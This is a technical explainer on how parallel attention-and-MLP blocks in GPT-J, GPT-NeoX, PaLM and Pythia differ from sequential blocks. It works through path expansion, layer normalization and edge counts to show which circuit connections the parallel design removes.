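# Parallel attention and MLP blocks in GPT-J, PaLM and Pythia, and their effect on circuits

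## The two block designs and the ideas needed to read their circuits

Nearly all current language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks, before predicting the next token. Each block contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Most transformers use sequential blocks, in which the attention module runs first and the MLP works on the vectors it has altered. A smaller family of models uses parallel blocks, which run both modules on the same input and add up the results. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, was the first of this family, followed by GPT-NeoX-20B, Google's PaLM and the Pythia models.

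Developers adopted the parallel block mainly because it runs faster on large clusters of chips. But attention in a parallel block cannot influence the MLP beside it, so the block lacks one type of connection that researchers can trace in other transformers. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, because Pythia is one of its standard test subjects while most other open models are sequential. A mechanism found in one design may not take the same form in the other.

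### The residual stream, attention heads and MLPs

Much of the field's terminology comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Its central idea is the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that the network keeps at each token position. The sum begins as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Every sublayer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the sum into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

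The residual stream carries information without processing it. Whatever one sublayer adds stays there for all later sublayers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can split the input of any sublayer into the contributions of everything that came before, and most circuit analysis depends on this.

An attention module consists of several heads. To produce its output at one position, a head first forms a query vector from the stream at that position, and a key vector from the stream at that position and every earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines a set of weights that sum to one, the attention pattern. The head then forms a value vector at each of those positions, averages the values using the weights, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In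 symbols, with xⱼ for the stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position j:

head output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_V · W_O

The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study where a head attends without knowing what it copies, and vice versa.

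Heads are narrow compared with the stream. The model card *GPT-J 6B* lists a stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 16 heads per layer, each working with 256 numbers. Two heads can therefore easily write to non-overlapping parts of the stream. Software usually joins the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to letting each head compute alone and summing the outputs, so no head reads what another head in the same layer produces.

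The MLP is simpler in form. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix:

m(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

The numbers in the middle are the neurons. GPT-J has 16,384 of them per layer, four times the width of its stream. The nonlinear function g allows a neuron to respond to a combination of features but not to any one of them alone. But an MLP works at one position at a time and has no access to the rest of the text. It can use the fact that the previous word was "Barack" only if an attention head has already moved that information to the current position.

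One more operation, layer normalization, rescales the stream vector to a standard size before a sublayer reads it. The equations below leave it out.

### Composition and circuits

Composition occurs when a later component uses what an earlier one wrote to the stream, which makes components more powerful. Two attention heads can compose in three ways, depending on where the earlier head's output enters the later head. In Q-composition, it enters the query and changes what the later head looks for. In K-composition, it enters the keys and changes which positions match the query. In V-composition, it enters the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved. Elhage and colleagues treat V-composition separately because the two moves combine into one, and the two heads behave like a single "virtual" head. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced in this way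 because they change the later head's attention pattern.

The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in a text that now ends in "Harry". A head in an early layer attends from every position to the previous token, and at "Potter" it writes that the previous token was "Harry". A head in a later layer builds its keys from this information and its query from the current token. The query from the final "Harry" matches the key at "Potter", and the head copies "Potter" as the prediction. Using an earlier head's output to build a later head's keys is called K-composition. It requires two layers, and in the small models Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads formed only in those with at least two attention layers.

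Composition can be detected in the weights as well as in behaviour. For V-composition, one multiplies the value-and-output matrices of the two heads and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the separate matrices. A high ratio means the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to.

The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in detail had no MLPs, an omission they call a major weakness. In a complete transformer, heads also feed MLPs, MLPs feed heads, and MLPs feed one another. The two block designs differ only in connections of these kinds, which the best-developed part of the theory does not cover.

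A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes the whole network as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one component to another if the first one's output can directly enter the second one's input, and a circuit is a subgraph. The induction mechanism above is a circuit of two heads and one important edge.

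Researchers find circuits by intervening in a running model. In *ablation*, they replace a component's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, then measure how much the prediction changes. A large change suggests the task depends on the component, but zeros can push the network into states that never arise in normal use. Later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes the change smaller.

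*Activation patching* runs the model on two related prompts, copies a component's output from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. *Path patching* changes only what one component receives from another and holds the remaining routes fixed.

### The two equations, and one token through each

Write x for the residual stream as it enters a layer, a for the attention module (the sum of all its heads) and m for the MLP. The sequential block, in the form that Ferrando and colleagues give for the standard transformer, takes two steps:

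y = x + a(x)

output = y + m(y)

The parallel block, as Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, write it, takes one:

output = x + a(x) + m(x)

Substituting the first line of the sequential block into the second gives x + a(x) + m(x + a(x)). The parallel block has the same three terms, except that the input to m is x instead of x + a(x).

A toy example with a stream of only three numbers shows the difference. It follows the token "Obama" in the phrase "Barack Obama" through one layer in the middle of a network. The first number is 1 if the token is "Obama". The second is 1 if the stream records that the preceding token was "Barack". The MLP can use the third to record that the phrase names a US president. The stream at this position is (1, 0, 0) when it enters the layer.

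One attention head attends to the previous token, "Barack", and writes (0, 1, 0). The MLP has a single neuron, which adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output goes into the third slot.

In the sequential block, the MLP reads (1, 1, 0). The neuron computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the stream leaves the layer as (1, 1, 1). In the parallel block, with the same weights, the MLP reads (1, 0, 0). The neuron computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the stream leaves as (1, 1, 0). Both facts about the phrase are present at the position, but the layer has not combined them. An MLP in the next layer can, because the stream it reads includes the head's output. For "Michelle Obama", the head would add nothing to the second number, and both designs would leave the third at zero.

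The parallel block therefore removes only one type of edge, the one from a layer's attention heads to that layer's MLP, which this report calls the same-layer connection. Neither design has edges between heads in the same layer. Neither has an edge from an MLP to its own layer's attention, since even in a sequential block the attention runs first. The parallel block keeps every edge from one layer to a later one, including the edge from a head to the MLP in the next layer. The three kinds of head-to-head composition always join heads in different layers, so a parallel model has everything that the textbook induction circuit requires.

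The missing edge is nevertheless missing everywhere, for every head in every layer, and in the final layer nothing can make up for it. A one-layer model, which Ferrando and colleagues use to explain path patching, shows why. With U for the unembedding matrix, the logits of a sequential one-layer model are

x · U + a(x) · U + m(x + a(x)) · U

In a sequential one-layer model, the attention output appears twice, once in the direct path to the logits and once in the MLP's input. Path patching can change either occurrence without changing the other, which separates attention's direct effect from its indirect effect. In a parallel one-layer model, the MLP term becomes m(x) · U. No later MLP receives the heads' output, so the indirect effect is zero by construction. The same is true of the last layer of any parallel model.

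### Which models use which block

The parallel block entered wide use through EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that trains and releases open models. In the 2021 release post for GPT-J, Aran Komatsuzaki listed the block as one of two minor architectural improvements and gave its purpose as "decreased communication" between chips. Later papers credit the design to Komatsuzaki and Ben Wang, who wrote the code.

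EleutherAI kept the parallel design for GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. Black and colleagues describe its architecture as almost identical to GPT-J's, except that a coding oversight gave the two sublayers separate layer normalizations. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM dates from April 2022, and the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists "parallel layers" among its differences from the ordinary decoder. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) traces PaLM's version to Wang and Komatsuzaki as well, and contrasts it with the standard "serialized" block. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues applied the design to a suite of models, including very small ones.

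The table below covers only models with public weights, because circuit researchers need the weights to examine a model's internals. It omits PaLM, whose weights Google has not released. The counts for Llama and Qwen come from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), those for OLMo from *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), and those for Tiny Aya from *Tiny Aya Base*, a documentation page from the cloud provider Vultr.

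| Model | Block | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | parallel | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | parallel | 44 | 64 |
| Pythia 70M | parallel | 6 | 8 |
| Pythia 160M | parallel | 12 | 12 |
| Pythia 410M | parallel | 24 | 16 |
| Pythia 1B | parallel | 16 | 8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | parallel | 24 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | parallel | 32 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | parallel | 32 | 32 |
| Pythia 12B | parallel | 36 | 40 |
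| Tiny Aya 3.35B | parallel | 36 | 16 |
| GPT-2 Small | sequential | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sequential | 32 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | sequential | 28 | 12 |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, 7B | sequential | 32 | 32 |

Larger Pythia models do not always have more layers. The 1B model has 16 and the 410M model has 24, so a comparison across sizes is not automatically a comparison across depths.

Among open models released in 2025 and 2026, the parallel block appears mainly in those from Cohere. The company's report *Command A* (2025) lists the parallel block as a design choice for a model with 111 billion parameters and describes the smaller Command R7B as architecturally similar. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model of the same name that covers 70 languages and also uses parallel blocks. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared ten open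 releases from January and February 2026 and picked out parallel blocks as the most noteworthy feature of Tiny Aya's architecture. It is less certain whether Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, uses them. Its model card, Cohere Labs' *command a plus 05 2026*, describes the same attention layout as Command A's but does not specify whether the attention and MLP sublayers still share an input.

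Most other models still use sequential blocks. *PaPaformer* (2025) describes the layer of Meta's Llama models as self-attention followed by a feedforward module (another name for the MLP), each adding its output to the stream separately. Raschka finds Alibaba's Qwen3 4B very similar to Llama 3.2 3B. Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 place their normalization steps differently from Llama but keep the sequential order. Many of the largest recent models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of MLPs of which only a few run for each token. The same question about what the sublayer reads applies to these models, with m standing for the active experts together.

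### Why Pythia matters so much

Only a minority of models in use have parallel blocks, but the design is much more prominent in interpretability research, mainly because of Pythia. Biderman and colleagues built the suite for scientific research. It has models at eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The eight models trained on each version received the same data in the same order. The team also released tools that reconstruct exactly which text a model received at each training step.

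Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights: one of the untrained network, ten from the first 512 steps at doubling intervals, and one for every thousand steps after that, up to step 143,000. Among the other suites Biderman and colleagues compared, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with 30, and Meta's OPT had two. Researchers can use Pythia to study when a circuit forms during training, or whether the same circuit appears in a model a hundred times larger, which they can't do with most released models. In one of the Pythia team's case studies, the link between how often a term occurs in the training data and how well a model handles tasks involving that term emerged only after about 65,000 steps, and only in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more.

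The Pythia suite is also the reason very small parallel models exist. Common advice at the time was to avoid parallel blocks below about six billion parameters, but Biderman and colleagues used them at every size because they valued a consistent design over the best score at each scale. The suite includes a six-layer model with eight heads per layer, which is small enough for a researcher to test every component individually.

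The Pythia models differ in size, training time and duplication in the data, but they all use the same block design, so comparing them with each other cannot show what the same-layer connection does. That evidence has to come from comparing Pythia with sequential models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* makes such a comparison, studying Pythia alongside OLMo and a set of GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained from different random seeds. It groups Pythia with GPT-2 by their normalization, although Pythia's blocks are parallel and GPT-2's are sequential.

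For five of Pythia's eight sizes, Biderman and colleagues list closer matches, "equivalent" models with the same dimensions. Those for Pythia 160M include GPT-Neo 125M and OPT-125M, which both use sequential blocks. GPT-Neo was also trained on the same corpus as Pythia, so comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment. But Pythia also encodes token positions differently and was trained with unusually large batches, so if a circuit appears in only one of them, the block design is one of several possible causes.

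## Path expansion when attention and MLP read the same input

Pythia 160M and GPT-Neo 125M differ in more than their block design, so before comparing their circuits it helps to know which differences the blocks could cause. Path expansion can help identify these by rewriting a network's output as a sum, with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues developed it for attention-only models. Once MLPs are added, sequential and parallel blocks produce different sums, and the terms that appear only in the sequential sum correspond to routes that a parallel model lacks.

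### Attention alone

An attention head is linear except in how it computes its attention pattern from queries and keys. With the pattern fixed, if the head's input is a sum of vectors, its output is the sum of what it would produce for each vector separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses them, which makes its logits a linear function of the tokens.

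Let A₀ stand for all the heads of layer 0 with their patterns frozen in this way, A₁ for those of layer 1, and I for the identity, which passes the stream along unchanged. Products below read from right to left, so A₁A₀ applies layer 0 first. Every term starts with the embedding and ends with the unembedding, so the formulas omit both. A model with two attention layers and no MLPs then computes

(I + A₁)(I + A₀) = I + A₀ + A₁ + A₁A₀

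Multiplying out the left side, which has one factor per layer, gives one term per route on the right. I is the direct route from embedding to unembedding, which can only predict the next token from the current one. A₀ and A₁ each go through the heads of one layer. A₁A₀ goes through the heads of both, which is V-composition. Q- and K-composition act on the attention patterns, so freezing the patterns hides them. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, includes Q- and K-composition and counts ten terms for the same model: three without composition, three with a single composition and four with several.

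### Adding the MLPs

The path expansion can include MLPs if one first approximates them by linear maps. As Taylor notes, an MLP allows only one kind of composition because it has a single input, whereas an attention head allows three.

Suppose for now that the MLP is just a matrix M. One layer of each design is then

sequential: (I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA

parallel: I + A + M

The extra term, MA, is the same-layer connection. For two layers the products are

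sequential: (I + M₁)(I + A₁)(I + M₀)(I + A₀)

parallel: (I + A₁ + M₁)(I + A₀ + M₀)

Multiplied out, the first gives 16 terms and the second gives nine. All nine also occur in the first.

| Sublayers on the route | Terms in both designs | Terms that vanish in the parallel design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I | none |
| 1 | A₀, M₀, A₁, M₁ | none |
| 2 | A₁A₀, A₁M₀, M₁A₀, M₁M₀ | M₀A₀, M₁A₁ |
| 3 | none | A₁M₀A₀, M₁M₀A₀, M₁A₁A₀, M₁A₁M₀ |
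| 4 | none | M₁A₁M₀A₀ |

Each of the seven terms missing from the parallel expansion contains M₀A₀ or M₁A₁, in which an MLP acts directly on the output of its own layer's attention. In a parallel model, a path can go through a layer's attention or its MLP, or skip the layer, but it can't go through both sublayers as it can in a sequential model.

The table compares the two designs with the same weights, but trained models would also differ in their weights. The parallel design keeps M₁A₀, so a trained parallel model can use that term for computation that a sequential model would do with M₀A₀. No term can replace M₁A₁ in this way, because a two-layer model has no later MLP.

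Sequential models do use these terms. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small whose activity depends on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Certain heads in that layer have stable attention patterns and write a roughly linear summary of the text so far, which the neurons then read through the M₀A₀ term. A parallel model could compute the same feature in its second layer at the earliest.

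### Expansions that stay exact

A real MLP is nonlinear. Its activation function, usually GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), acts on a neuron's whole input, so the neuron's output doesn't split into one part per route. Elhage and colleagues therefore stop the expansion one step earlier, at each neuron's pre-activation (its value before the activation function is applied), which is still a linear function of the stream.

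In a sequential one-layer model, an MLP neuron's pre-activation is the sum of one direct term and one term per head. The direct term gives the effect of the token at the neuron's own position. A head's term gives the effect of any other token if that head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues compare this with a convolutional network, except that the neuron has a separate set of weights for each head rather than for each neighbouring position. In a parallel one-layer model, the neuron has only the direct weights. In a deeper parallel model, it also has a set of weights for each head in earlier layers, but none for the heads in its own layer.

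Changing the MLP also makes a complete expansion possible. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, considers bilinear layers, which compute two linear functions of the stream and multiply the results number by number:

m(x) = W_out((W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x))

The symbol ⊙ stands for this elementwise multiplication. In a sequential layer the MLP reads x + a, where a is the attention output. Leaving out W_out, which applies to every term, the product becomes

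(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x) + (W₁a) ⊙ (W₂x) + (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂a) + (W₁a) ⊙ (W₂a)

Sharkey derives these four terms for a one-layer sequential transformer. A parallel layer has only the first. The second and third multiply a feature already at the position by a feature that attention has moved there, and the fourth multiplies two features that attention has moved there. So the parallel layer doesn't multiply old information by newly arrived information, but it still adds them, since a(x) goes into the stream as usual.

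Bilinear layers are similar to layers that language models use. SwiGLU, for example, is a bilinear layer with an activation function applied to one of the two factors. In earlier work that Sharkey cites, bilinear layers at around 120 million parameters performed at least as well per parameter as ReLU or GELU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU.

### The difference for an ordinary MLP

For any MLP, given the same weights and the same input x, the outputs of the two layers differ by

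m(x + a(x)) − m(x)

Over several layers the differences compound, because each layer also receives a different input from the one before.

If a(x) is small, the difference is roughly J(x)·a(x), the nonlinear counterpart of the term MA. Here J(x) is the Jacobian of the MLP at x, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the bilinear layer, the second and third terms sum to exactly this product, and the fourth is the error. Halving the attention output halves J(x)·a(x) and cuts the error to a quarter.

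With ReLU neurons, the approximation is exact if adding the attention output to the stream does not change the sign of any neuron's pre-activation. Sharkey describes ReLU as a mask of ones and zeros, which keeps positive pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. As long as the mask stays the same, the MLP is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so J(x)·a(x) equals the difference exactly.

A neuron whose pre-activation does change sign introduces an error. Suppose the pre-activation goes from −1 to 2. The output rises by 2, but the Jacobian predicts no change because the neuron was off at x. If the pre-activation goes from 1 to −2 instead, the output falls by 1, but the Jacobian predicts a fall of 3. In both cases the error equals the size of the new pre-activation. Pythia's GELU neurons have no sharp switch, so the approximation is rarely exact for them, and it gets worse near zero, where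 the function curves most.

One could also freeze the mask, as Elhage and colleagues freeze attention patterns. Biases aside, this makes the expansion with M exact for one input. But the mask depends on x + a(x) in the sequential MLP and on x alone in the parallel MLP, so M may differ between the two.

Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*, argue that the parallel design works because the attention output is small. They compared the lengths of the attention module's input x and its output a(x) in every layer of RoBERTa-large, and concluded that a(x) is small enough for x and x + a(x) to be close. If so, the MLP should do much the same with either as its input.

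This supports the approximation on average, but it may still fail for a given circuit. Suppose a stream vector is the sum of 100 orthogonal features of size 1, so its length is 10. If a head adds another orthogonal feature of size 1, the attention output is only a tenth as long as the stream, but it may activate a previously inactive neuron that reads the new feature. RoBERTa-large also normalizes the stream after each addition, whereas GPT-J and GPT-NeoX normalize only the copy that a sublayer reads, so the ratio of lengths may not be the same in those models.

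A parallel layer is easier to decompose than a sequential one. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) splits each layer's update into an attention contribution and an MLP contribution, and tests the method on Pythia-410M. In a sequential layer, the MLP contribution also depends on the state of the stream after attention, but in Pythia both contributions are functions of the same state. Changing the attention output of one Pythia layer therefore changes that layer's output by exactly the same amount, because the MLP contribution stays the same.

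### "Michael Jordan" in both designs

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) begins with a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so some part of the network has to respond to the two together.

A single ReLU neuron can do it, in the same way as the one in the "Barack Obama" example. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives this as the simplest case:

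output = ReLU(is_jordan + is_michael − 1)

The neuron has a threshold of 1. As before, only a head in its own layer supplies the information about the previous token. The table gives the neuron's pre-activation for four names, and its output is that number or zero, whichever is larger.

| Name | Sequential layer | Parallel layer |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
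| Michael Smith | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Keith Smith | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The neuron fires only for Michael Jordan in the sequential layer and never fires in the parallel layer. Lowering its threshold in the parallel layer doesn't help, because it then fires for every Jordan.

The DeepMind team uses a measure that shows the problem extends beyond this neuron. Their "non-linear excess" is the response to the full name, minus the responses to the two names that each share only one part with it, plus the response to a name that shares neither. A purely additive response scores 0, an AND scores 1 and an OR scores −1. The sequential neuron above scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the parallel one scores 0.

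With frozen attention patterns, the output of the parallel layer scores 0 whatever its weights. The terms x and m(x) depend only on the surname, and a(x) is a sum of one part from each name, so all the terms cancel. A head with an unfrozen pattern could do better, since it computes its attention weight from both tokens and could attend to "Michael" more strongly from "Jordan" than from "Smith".

Without that help, the next layer's MLP does the computation instead, as it did for "Barack Obama". In the expansion, M₁A₀ replaces M₀A₀, so the earliest point at which a head can read the result is one layer later.

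The Jacobian approximation also fails in this example. Before the head adds its output, the neuron's pre-activation is 0, so the neuron is off and the approximation predicts no change, but the true change is 1. The approximation would fail even if the neuron weren't exactly at its threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the pre-activation would go from −0.5 to 0.5, and the predicted change would still be zero. Any ReLU neuron that computes this kind of AND has to be off without the head's information and on with it, and this change of sign makes the approximation fail. The linear expansion correctly identifies the missing route but can badly underestimate its effect.

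### The same expansion in Pythia 2.8B

Google DeepMind's team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the first two layers to a sum of terms very like the ones above. They froze the attention patterns and replaced the output of the MLP in layer 1 with its average. At the surname's position, the stream after layer 1 then contains

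- from the surname: I and M₀
- from the first name: A₀, A₁ and A₁M₀

plus a constant. M₀ can appear here even though the MLP is nonlinear, because in a parallel model MLP0 reads only the token at its own position and so amounts to a lookup table. In a sequential model, MLP0 at the surname would read x + a(x), which may already mix the two names, and the sum would not separate so cleanly.

In the toy example, MLP1 would now combine the names, since it is the first MLP that can read what the heads of layer 0 wrote. In Pythia, MLP1 contributes little. When it is averaged out, a linear classifier that reads the sport from the stream after layer 6 still has 81% accuracy, down from 85%. Freezing the attention patterns as well makes little further difference, so pair-specific attention of the kind described above also contributes little. Most of the lookup happens in MLPs 2 to 6.

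Single neurons that each detect a name are not the explanation either. When Google DeepMind's team cut the connections between these MLPs, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections starting at MLP2, so the later MLPs depend on intermediate results. The team also measured how much of the total non-linear excess came from neurons that compute an AND themselves and pass it directly to the head that reads out the sport. The median was about 23%, far below the 100% that detection by single neurons would predict, though the team warns that the measurement involved many subjective choices.

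In this case, several MLPs each do part of the lookup, so the next layer does not necessarily do all the work when a parallel layer cannot combine two tokens. The experiment did not include a comparable sequential model, which might also spread the lookup over several layers.

### Layer normalization

The equations so far leave out layer normalization, which works in two steps. The first subtracts the average of the vector's numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation σ(x):

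n(x) = (x − mean(x)) / σ(x)

The second multiplies each number by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β, giving LN(x) = γ ⊙ n(x) + β. GPT-J uses one normalization per layer for both sublayers, and GPT-NeoX, through its coding oversight, has two:

GPT-J: x + a(LN(x)) + m(LN(x))

GPT-NeoX: x + a(LN₁(x)) + m(LN₂(x))

Black and colleagues noticed the oversight too late in training to start again.

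The two versions look different, but they can compute the same functions. LN₁ and LN₂ normalize the same vector, so n(x) is identical in both and only the gains and biases differ. The sublayer's next step is a matrix multiplication, which can absorb them. For the MLP, with input matrix W_in and bias b,

W_in(γ₂ ⊙ n(x) + β₂) + b = (W_in · diag(γ₂)) · n(x) + (W_in · β₂ + b)

where diag(γ₂) is a matrix with the gains along its diagonal. The first bracket on the right is simply a new input matrix and the second a new bias. A neuron with weights 3 and 1 on two features, and gains of 2 and 5, is the same as a neuron with weights 6 and 5 and no gains.

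After the same step for the query, key and value matrices, both sublayers read plain n(x), so the model needs only one normalization. Conversely, a model with one normalization is a special case of a model with two, where both are the same. Merging the normalizations this way requires the attention matrices to have biases. If they don't, one can instead keep attention's normalization gains and biases as the shared ones and adjust only the MLP's weights, provided that none of those gains is zero.

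Two ways of writing the same functions can still train differently, but Black and colleagues found no difference in performance in small-scale experiments. For circuit analysis, one can fold the gains and biases into the weights and treat GPT-J and GPT-NeoX as having the same block.

In a sequential layer, attention reads the normalized input n(x), and the MLP reads n(x + a(x)). Folding removes the gains and biases as before, but the two sublayers still divide by different standard deviations, and the MLP's depends on attention's output. Attention can therefore affect a neuron even if it writes to none of the directions that the neuron reads.

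Suppose the stream is x = (1, −1, 1, −1) and a neuron subtracts the second number from the first, with a threshold of 1. The mean of x is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged. The heads add (0, 0, 6, −6), which doesn't change the first two numbers. In a parallel layer, the neuron reads x and gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it fires. In a sequential layer, the stream is now (1, −1, 7, −7), with a standard deviation of 5. Normalization shrinks the first two numbers to 0.2 and −0.2, so the neuron gets 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 and doesn't fire. The attention output in this example is unrealistically large. In a stream of thousands of numbers, a single head usually changes the scale much less, but the change affects every neuron in the MLP.

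In a parallel layer, σ(x) doesn't depend on a(x), so this effect is absent until the next layer, whose normalization does include a(x). The shared σ also makes the terms of the expansion easier to compare. Elhage and colleagues treat division by σ as a variable weight on every path through that normalization, and warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. In a parallel model with linearized MLPs, A₁A₀ and M₁A₀ have the same weights because attention and MLP use the same σ in each layer. In a sequential model, the last step of M₁A₀ uses a different σ, which changes whenever a head in layer 1 does.

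## How many compositions and how much depth are lost

For two layers with linearized MLPs, the expansion has 16 terms in the sequential design and nine in the parallel one, a loss of 44%. In a larger model, the loss can be below 1% or above 99%, depending on what one counts. The counts below are for a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, the shape of both GPT-2 Small (sequential) and Pythia 160M (parallel).

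### Paths

If each attention module counts as one unit, a path has four ways through a sequential layer and three through a parallel one, where it can't use both sublayers. Over 12 layers this gives

sequential: 4¹² = 16,777,216

parallel: 3¹² = 531,441

so 97% of the paths disappear. Counting each head separately makes the loss look larger still. A sequential layer then offers 26 ways through (one of 12 heads or none, with or without the MLP) and a parallel layer offers 14, which over 12 layers is a loss of 99.94%.

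These percentages overstate the effect. All 16.2 million paths missing from the first count go through at least one of 12 same-layer connections, one per layer. A model also can't adjust its paths one at a time, because they are all products of the same 24 sublayers.

The lost paths are also mainly long ones. In a sequential model, a path through k sublayers can use any k of the 24. A parallel model allows only one sublayer per layer, so the path uses k of the 12 layers and either attention or the MLP in each.

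| Sublayers on the path | Sequential | Parallel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0% |
| 2 | 276 | 264 | 4% |
| 3 | 2,024 | 1,760 | 13% |
| 4 | 10,626 | 7,920 | 25% |
| 6 | 134,596 | 59,136 | 56% |
| 8 | 735,471 | 126,720 | 83% |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 4,096 | 99.8% |
| 13 or more | 7,036,530 | 0 | 100% |

A raw count gives a path through 20 sublayers the same weight as a path through one. If every sublayer instead passes on a tenth of what enters it, a path through k sublayers has weight 0.1ᵏ. The weights add up to 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.85 in the sequential model and 1.2¹² ≈ 8.92 in the parallel one, so the parallel model loses about 9% of the total weight, compared with 97% of the raw count. The tenth is only illustrative, and training can make a particular long path much stronger than its length suggests.

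Some evidence suggests that long paths contribute little. Elhage and colleagues repeatedly ran a two-layer attention-only model with frozen attention patterns. Each run used the head outputs saved from the previous one, which allowed paths through one more head. Paths through two heads improved the predictions only slightly. The test covers only V-composition in a very small model, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that such paths matter more in larger models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) cites a 2016 finding by Veit and colleagues that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks, with effective gradient paths far shorter than the full depth.

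### Edges

Circuit researchers more often count edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. One can derive this total by counting the outputs that each component can read.

A head in layer ℓ can read from the embedding, from 12ℓ earlier heads and from ℓ earlier MLPs, which makes 1 + 13ℓ sources. The sum over layers 0 to 11 is 12 + 13 × 66 = 870 sources. With 12 heads per layer and three inputs per head, the heads have 36 × 870 = 31,320 incoming edges.

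A sequential MLP has the same 1 + 13ℓ sources plus the 12 heads of its own layer, so the MLPs have 870 + 144 = 1,014 incoming edges. The output reads from the embedding, all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs, which adds 157:

sequential: 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

parallel: 31,320 + 870 + 157 = 32,347

The loss is 144 edges, or 0.4%. Sorting the edges by type shows where it falls.

| Edge | Sequential | Parallel |
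|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 28,512 | 28,512 |
| MLP to head | 2,376 | 2,376 |
| Embedding to head | 432 | 432 |
| Head to MLP | 936 | 792 |
| Embedding or MLP to MLP | 78 | 78 |
| Any component to output | 157 | 157 |

Head-to-head edges make up most of the total, partly because each pair of heads counts three times. Among head-to-MLP edges alone, the parallel layout loses 144 of 936, or 15%.

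This last percentage has a simple general form. With L layers and H heads per layer, a sequential model has H·L(L + 1)/2 head-to-MLP edges, and a parallel model lacks H·L of them. The fraction lost is

HL ÷ (HL(L + 1)/2) = 2/(L + 1)

The share of attention-to-MLP compositions that parallel blocks remove depends only on the number of layers. It is 2/7, or 29%, for Pythia 70M with six layers, 7% for GPT-J with 28, and 1.7% for PaLM 540B with 118. Pythia 1B loses a larger share than the smaller Pythia 410M (12% against 8%) because it has fewer layers.

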